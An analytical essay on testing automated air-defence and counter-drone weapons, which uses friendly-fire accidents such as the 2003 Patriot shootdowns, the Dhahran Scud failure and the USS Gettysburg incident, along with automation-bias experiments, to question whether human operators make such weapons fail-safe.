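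Under the memo, a delivery counts as a success only if operators can use the system lawfully and safely. The task force also adopted standard testing guidelines for counter-drone technology in March 2026. But the memo's incentives favour approval, because an official who refuses a request must justify the refusal in writing, while ExecutiveGov's account mentions no matching duty for one who approves a poorly tested system.

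In his corrected copy, dated 5 November, Hegseth tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", Vincent reports. The corrections she describes removed references to a deputy general counsel and sent completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser instead. They did not add a test standard or define how much new interference counts as a material change.

### Fielding early or testing first

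Supporters of rapid fielding argue that a weapon improves fastest when troops use it. Anduril defends giving soldiers "an 85 percent solution" now rather than a perfect one too late. Its best evidence is the Ghost drone, which struggled against jamming in Ukraine. According to Anduril, its engineers worked alongside units there and redesigned the drone, and the new version later met performance standards in US government jamming tests. Field use also provides data on how often each fault occurs, which testers badly need and seldom have.

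Anduril has an interest in the argument, and it omits the most relevant figure, its failure rate. It cites thousands of tests a year and more than 1,200 flight hours for Ghost X in Army units. In November 2025 two of its Altius drones crashed during Air Force tests. Two crashes in ten flights would be alarming, while two in a thousand might be acceptable for a small drone. The company described the crashes as isolated, but that does not show which of these rates is closer to the actual one.

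Wood makes a stronger case for tolerating failure during development. He argues that if every setback brings calls to cancel a project, developers will hide more of their errors without making fewer. A company that knew about the F-22's date fault could have kept the aircraft away from the International Date Line until a war required it to cross. This is a good reason not to punish the Navy for a trial in which boats stopped, but it doesn't justify sending a weapon to war before its trials, and Wood himself wants thorough and transparent testing first.

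Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, argues that operating self-driving cars on real roads exposed latent failures, so relying only on simulation to test AI in weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights. She expects AI in weapons to handle uncertainty poorly, as the cars do, and calls for physical test ranges and common evaluation protocols.

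Learning in use works only where someone can detect the errors, and wrong identifications are among the hardest to detect. Advocates of speed could point out that the cars revealed many of their problems in service, but a car company can usually recover the vehicle, its recordings and an account of what was on the road. A drone that strikes the wrong truck behind enemy lines destroys its own camera, and its makers may never learn of the mistake.

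Hegseth has argued that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Delay and hidden faults both cause harm, and a simple calculation can compare them. Suppose a base without the airfield gun suffers 0.02 successful drone attacks a month that the gun would have stopped. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance the gun has a fault that would cause 0.05 shots a month at friendly aircraft, an expected 0.015 a month. If the two kinds of loss are equally bad, fielding the gun immediately gives the lower expected monthly loss.

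Over a year, testing first becomes the better choice if it takes less than nine months. An untested gun causes an expected 12 × 0.015 = 0.18 wrong shots if nobody finds the fault. If testing takes m months and removes the fault, the base suffers an expected 0.02m successful attacks while it waits, which reaches 0.18 at nine months. With six weeks of trials, the figure is 0.03 attacks, a sixth of the expected number of wrong shots from the untested gun. Using the gun immediately is better only when attacks are frequent, the fault is unlikely or the trials would take very long.

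The base can often install the gun at once in a manual mode, with an operator authorising each shot, while testers feed bad inputs to another copy. The crew gains experience, and the recordings show how often the radar or IFF equipment fails. These benefits justify early use in manual mode, but not in a mode that fires unless someone intervenes, because there a fault can take effect before anyone can learn from it. Programmes should complete the live and injected-fault trials for that mode before they switch it on, and repeat the relevant ones when the gun moves to a place with different aircraft or interference.

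## Accidents in service and the operator as backup

Accidents in service happen under the conditions of actual use rather than conditions chosen by testers for a range trial. Investigators also examine the crew's training, orders and displays, so their findings can show what people did with bad data.

In most of the accidents below, a person approved the shot or was supposed to be able to stop it. The cases therefore also test the common claim that an operator makes an automated weapon fail-safe.

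### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It identified such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The Tornado's descent fitted the profile, and its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the aircrew did not know about.

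The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They queried the track, got no reply and fired. According to the inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army site, puts the time from classification to the aircraft's destruction at three minutes.

US Central Command blamed the transponder. It found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed eight contributory factors, including the rules themselves. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. Training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had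 waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, but the codes would not have helped if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, since it could not then have answered encrypted or unencrypted queries.

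Eleven days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes the sequence. After the loss of the Tornado, the battery kept its launchers on standby so that they could not fire until a person took a further step, but this safeguard worked only if everyone remembered which mode the system was in. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, headquarters ordered the crew to bring the launchers to ready. The system was in automatic firing mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

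A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reviewed both shootdowns. It found that the encrypted IFF system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises, and that a battery could be almost cut off from the rest of the air defences. The operating protocol was largely automatic, which the task force thought necessary against heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The automation worked well against missiles, with all or nearly all of the nine engagements succeeding, but it was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

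### The missed Scud at Dhahran

Twelve years earlier, Patriot had failed in the opposite way. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Patriot battery protecting the air base at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US barracks and killed 28 soldiers.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the computer handled time. After a first detection, the system predicted where the object would appear next and searched only a small window around that position. If the object was there, the system confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it.

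The prediction depended on a clock that counted tenths of a second. To convert the count into seconds, the software had to multiply it by 0.1, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer worked with 24 bits and cut off the rest of the number, so it lost about 0.0000000954 seconds with every tenth. In 100 hours there are 3.6 million tenths:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

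The battery had been running for about that long. GAO's figures imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second, so the window was in the wrong place by

0.3433 × 2,000 ≈ 687 metres

Elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the shift about 575 metres. Either shift was enough for the system to lose the missile. GAO reports that the window shifted by 20% after eight hours and that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The last two percentages below assume that the shift kept growing at the same rate as in the first eight hours.

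| Hours of continuous running | Clock error | Shift of the window | Shift as a share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m | 250% |

A clock error would normally cancel out, because the prediction needs only the interval between two readings of the same clock. This one did not, the computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in a 1992 article, because an earlier update had put a more accurate conversion into only some parts of the program. The software was therefore subtracting times that contained different errors.

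Two weeks before the attack, the Army had received the Israeli data showing the 20% shift. Officials corrected the software but did not use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. A restart would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

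The crew had little chance of noticing the fault. *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991) relays an Aviation Week article reporting that the system never displayed the Scud, even after other units had warned the battery by voice and data link. The article attributed the failure to the Scud flying faster than the software allowed for. GAO's explanation is better supported because its auditors examined the program itself.

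Patriot's designers expected it to run for only a few hours at one location, so a test based on that assumption would have missed the fault. The Army ran an endurance test after the war.

Patriot systems failed to engage a Scud in 1991 and made two unintended engagements in 2003. A more cautious firing rule might have saved the Tornado, but no firing rule could have stopped the Scud, because the system lost track of it before a firing decision could be made.

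### The South African gun accident

In October 2007, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung round during a South African army exercise at Lohatlha and fired towards the neighbouring guns, killing nine soldiers. The official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, in which a small pin in the gun sheared. Early press reports had suggested a computer fault, and the accident is still cited in debates about autonomous weapons as an example of software going out of control.

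The inquiry found no errors in the sensor data, so the accident is not evidence about automated targeting, but it does show how little an operator can do once a gun is firing. Guns of this type fire about 1,100 rounds a minute from two barrels, or about 36 rounds in the two seconds an operator might need to reach a stop button. A physical barrier that kept the barrels from pointing at other crews would have been a better safeguard because it would not have depended on anyone's reactions.

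### The USS Gettysburg shootdown

In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had launched drones and cruise missiles at the ships that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles. The two aviators in the first jet ejected before the missile reached them. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

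Several sources of data had failed or degraded. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The IFF equipment had suffered intermittent faults, including stale data and replies that did not appear on the display. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and that a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

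The cruiser's crew saw two aircraft labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and observers on board believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The people on watch did not know that the IFF system was out of order, so a missing reply would have looked like evidence about the aircraft. Software that does not check its own receiver makes the same mistake in the earlier calculation.

After the first launch, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, and the battle watch captain took almost five minutes to give the order to hold fire. The two launches were about a minute apart, so the order came too late to save either jet.

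U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group. The full investigation also found that the commanding officer's decision to shoot was wrong, given all the information available to him. These findings mostly concern people, but the Navy also found that the IFF software problem affected other ships, which retraining one crew would not have fixed. It has spent more than $55 million on correcting deficiencies in the Aegis weapon system since the accident.

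A human decided to fire in this case. Scharre describes human approval as a natural fail-safe. That holds for a weapon that stops and waits for approval, but the person may still make the wrong decision.

### Friendly fire and a missed drone in 2026

In summer 2026, South Korean forces misidentified a US Marine Corps drone taking part in a joint exercise, triggering the military's highest-level counter-drone response. South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff found that an officer had received a text message about the flight the day before, but treated it as routine and did not pass it on, according to the Korea Times' *Military seeks closer coordination with US forces after drone misidentification* (2026). The text mentioned only an altitude already approved for live fire, while an attached photo of a document gave the drone's real altitude. The Joint Chiefs also found that the US side had not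 completed the formal approval.

The missing input was a flight plan, so a test campaign that injected only sensor faults would have missed this case. Testers could cover it by withholding or delaying the information people normally supply.

A much more serious accident in Kuwait still has no published explanation. Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during the war with Iran, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six aircrew ejected safely. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service also lists the losses as friendly fire. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one piloted Kuwaiti fighter was involved (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*).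 If they are right, the accident may have had little to do with automated ground defences, so it is too early to use it as evidence about them.

Less than a day earlier, also in Kuwait, US forces had missed a real threat, an Iranian drone that hit a command post at Port Shuaiba and killed six soldiers. The Army's report concluded that radar had not detected the drone and no alarm had sounded, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Soldiers had taken off their protective gear after an "all clear" about 20 minutes before the strike. An operator can't act as a backup when no sensor detects the threat.

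### USS Vincennes and correct data misread

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner correctly, and its recordings showed a steady climb and a civilian IFF code. But crew members reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, and they identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats.

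US investigators attributed the misreading to stress and to "scenario fulfilment", in which people fit new information to what they already expect. The crew also had some misleading evidence. One operator's equipment was still querying the area around the airport, so he read a military IFF code that probably came from another aircraft on the ground. The large displays did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing, so the crew had to compare successive altitude figures while listening to several voice circuits.

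Fault injection might not have predicted this accident, since the main sensor data never degraded. A tester would have had to measure how often a tired or frightened crew misread a correct display.

### When operator and machine share the same data

An operator is a useful backup only if they have access to some information other than what misled the machine. In the accidents, the correct information often existed somewhere else.

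| Case | What the crew saw | Where better information existed |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | A missile symbol and no IFF reply | The wider air picture at battalion headquarters |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Apparently no Scud | Warnings from other units |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Two "unknown" aircraft | The carrier that was recovering the jets |
| South Korea, 2026 | An unidentified aircraft | A document attached to a text message |
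| Vincennes, 1988 | Altitude figures that were easy to misread | The ship's own tracking data |

In the first four cases, the crews had screens, but the better information did not reach them in a form they could use. The effect on safety is similar to that of the emergency brake described earlier, which failed when it used the same false data as the system it was meant to correct.

Suppose a weapon makes 1,000 wrong recommendations, and half come from faults that also make the operator's screen look normal. The operator approves all 500 of those. In the other 500, an instrument shows the error and the operator catches 90%. The operator therefore stops 450 wrong shots and lets 550 through, a success rate of 45%. A programme that tested its crews only with visible errors would report a rate of 90%.

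Operators who rely on the same data as the system can check it with someone else, but that takes time. A missile that appears 20 kilometres away at twice the speed of sound arrives in about 30 seconds. If the operator needs 10 seconds to notice the alert and 15 to get an answer from another ship, five seconds remain to defend the ship. A crew watching a slow drone has longer, so whether an operator is a real safeguard or only a nominal one can depend on the kind of error.

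### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss an event because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the machine even though other information contradicts it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges to watch. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, while those without an aid responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they had been told the gauges were fully reliable.

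Professional experience does not remove the effect. In a related 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, 25 airline pilots missed about 55% of the events that the automation failed to report.

How well operators catch a machine's failures also depends on how predictable the machine is. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers to supervise an automated engine monitor while they did two other tasks. The volunteers detected about 33% of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when its reliability varied. Steady performance is normally desirable in a weapon, but it gives the operator less reason to keep checking.

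Operators can also fail because they have too much to supervise. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight in a simulation and redirect them to urgent new targets. Performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles. The results suggested that people begin to fail when they are busy more than about 70% of the time. A crew that can supervise one gun well may therefore be unable to supervise a dozen, particularly if a shared fault makes all the guns need attention at once.

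More recent experiments have tested military decisions, but mostly with civilian participants. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short introductory course could make a new operator trust a system too much.

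Holbrook and colleagues (2024) briefly showed people images of targets and asked them to identify enemies and civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their choices at random. Participants reversed most of the choices it disagreed with, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

These percentages do not give the error rate of a weapon crew. Most participants faced no danger and had only brief training, so a professional crew might do better. But experimenters plant failures much more often than a well-tested weapon produces them, and someone who meets a fault several times in an hour has more reason to stay alert than someone who has watched an accurate system for six months. Real crews could therefore do worse, and there are too few public studies of serving air-defence crews to settle which effect is larger.

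### Hawley's work on Patriot crews

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied Patriot crews after the 2003 shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that automation had turned operators into supervisors, but the Army had not redesigned their job or training to match. Routine drills made crews quick at the correct sequence of actions but gave them too little practice in judging whether the computer was wrong.

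Hawley also thinks that people are badly suited to the role. A supervisor may watch an uneventful screen for hours and then have to understand an unfamiliar situation and overrule the system within a minute. He concludes that an inadequately trained crew operates "a de facto fully automated system". Because the controls still allow a person to intervene, the weapon can meet a rule on operator supervision even though that supervision provides little protection.

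The 2003 record supports Hawley's concern. The Defense Science Board's figures imply 11 Patriot engagements, of which two, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. But his argument rests largely on long experience with the weapon and on its accidents, which don't show how much of the problem came from training. Even a well-trained Patriot crew might have shot down the Tornado, since they would have had the same symbol on the display, the same lack of an IFF reply and about a minute to decide.

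### How to make intervention work

Defenders of human supervision reply that these are faults of design and preparation and can be corrected. There is good evidence that some corrections help.

Training should include cases where the machine is wrong. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) studied 24 people who used a diagnostic aid in a simulated control room. Those who had experienced its failures in training checked more of the evidence before accepting its advice, although the training did not eliminate overreliance on the aid. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as individuals, so adding a second operator at the same screen is a weak safeguard.

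Showing operators how confident the system is at each moment can also help. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested 30 instructor pilots with an aid that diagnosed ice on an aircraft. Pilots who saw its confidence change from moment to moment had fewer ice-related stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. Such a display would not help with the smoothing camera defect described earlier, which leaves the recogniser's confidence high.

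Independent information addresses the cause more directly. After the Tornado accident, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to give a cockpit warning of every IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors for friendly aircraft and more operator control. A corridor gives the weapon's crew evidence that does not come from the aircraft's transponder, although an aircraft can still leave the corridor through a navigation error.

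The US Navy's experience is a warning against relying on organisational culture alone. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compared the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and found that the Navy's approach to automation kept people more closely involved. But in December 2024 the Gettysburg, an Aegis ship, shot down a friendly jet.

Operators can therefore reduce unintended engagements, but a programme should claim credit for them only against faults they have detected and stopped in realistic tests. Testers should corrupt the operator's display along with the weapon's data, include long quiet periods, and give the crew no more time than they would have in combat. They should also count how often the crew vetoes valid shots. A crew that stops 95% of wrong shots but also blocks one valid shot in five may be a good safeguard for a loitering munition but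 a dangerous one for a ship under missile attack.

### The limits of accident evidence

Accidents show what can go wrong, but rarely how often. In Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about 1 in 20,000. With only two events, and assuming they were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700. The rate depends even more on the choice of denominator. The same two accidents are 18% of Patriot engagements, but the Defense Science Board thought that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Nobody published how many of those aircraft the system identified correctly, or how often an operator overruled it and prevented a shot.

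The known cases are also skewed towards accidents that attract publicity. When a weapon hits an allied aircraft, a crew is missing, there is a wreck, and a government wants an explanation. If it hits the wrong truck in enemy territory, its operators may record a success. A miss can also go unrecorded if the missile lands in an empty field.

The US military withholds much of what investigators do learn. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the Navy redacted many of the conclusions about the Gettysburg. The Army blanked out more than 50 pages on Port Shuaiba. At Dhahran, some evidence was never recorded because US commanders had declined to use external data recorders, fearing the devices might shut the system down. Even for the 2003 shootdowns, the task force warned that there was often too little data to identify the exact causes.

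First official accounts can be wrong too. In September 2025, Danish soldiers fired at what they took for a drone, and their military initially said the shots came about ten minutes after an airliner had passed. In a revised report, it acknowledged that the shots came earlier and may have been fired as the airliner passed, according to Swissinfo's *Las Fuerzas Armadas danesas admiten fallos en un informe*.

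The best-documented accidents also involve systems that classified objects by rules people had written. British investigators could examine the Patriot's criteria and conclude they were too broad for Iraq. A learned recogniser has no written criteria to examine, so to explain a wrong identification, investigators would need the exact software version and the images it received, which may not survive the strike.
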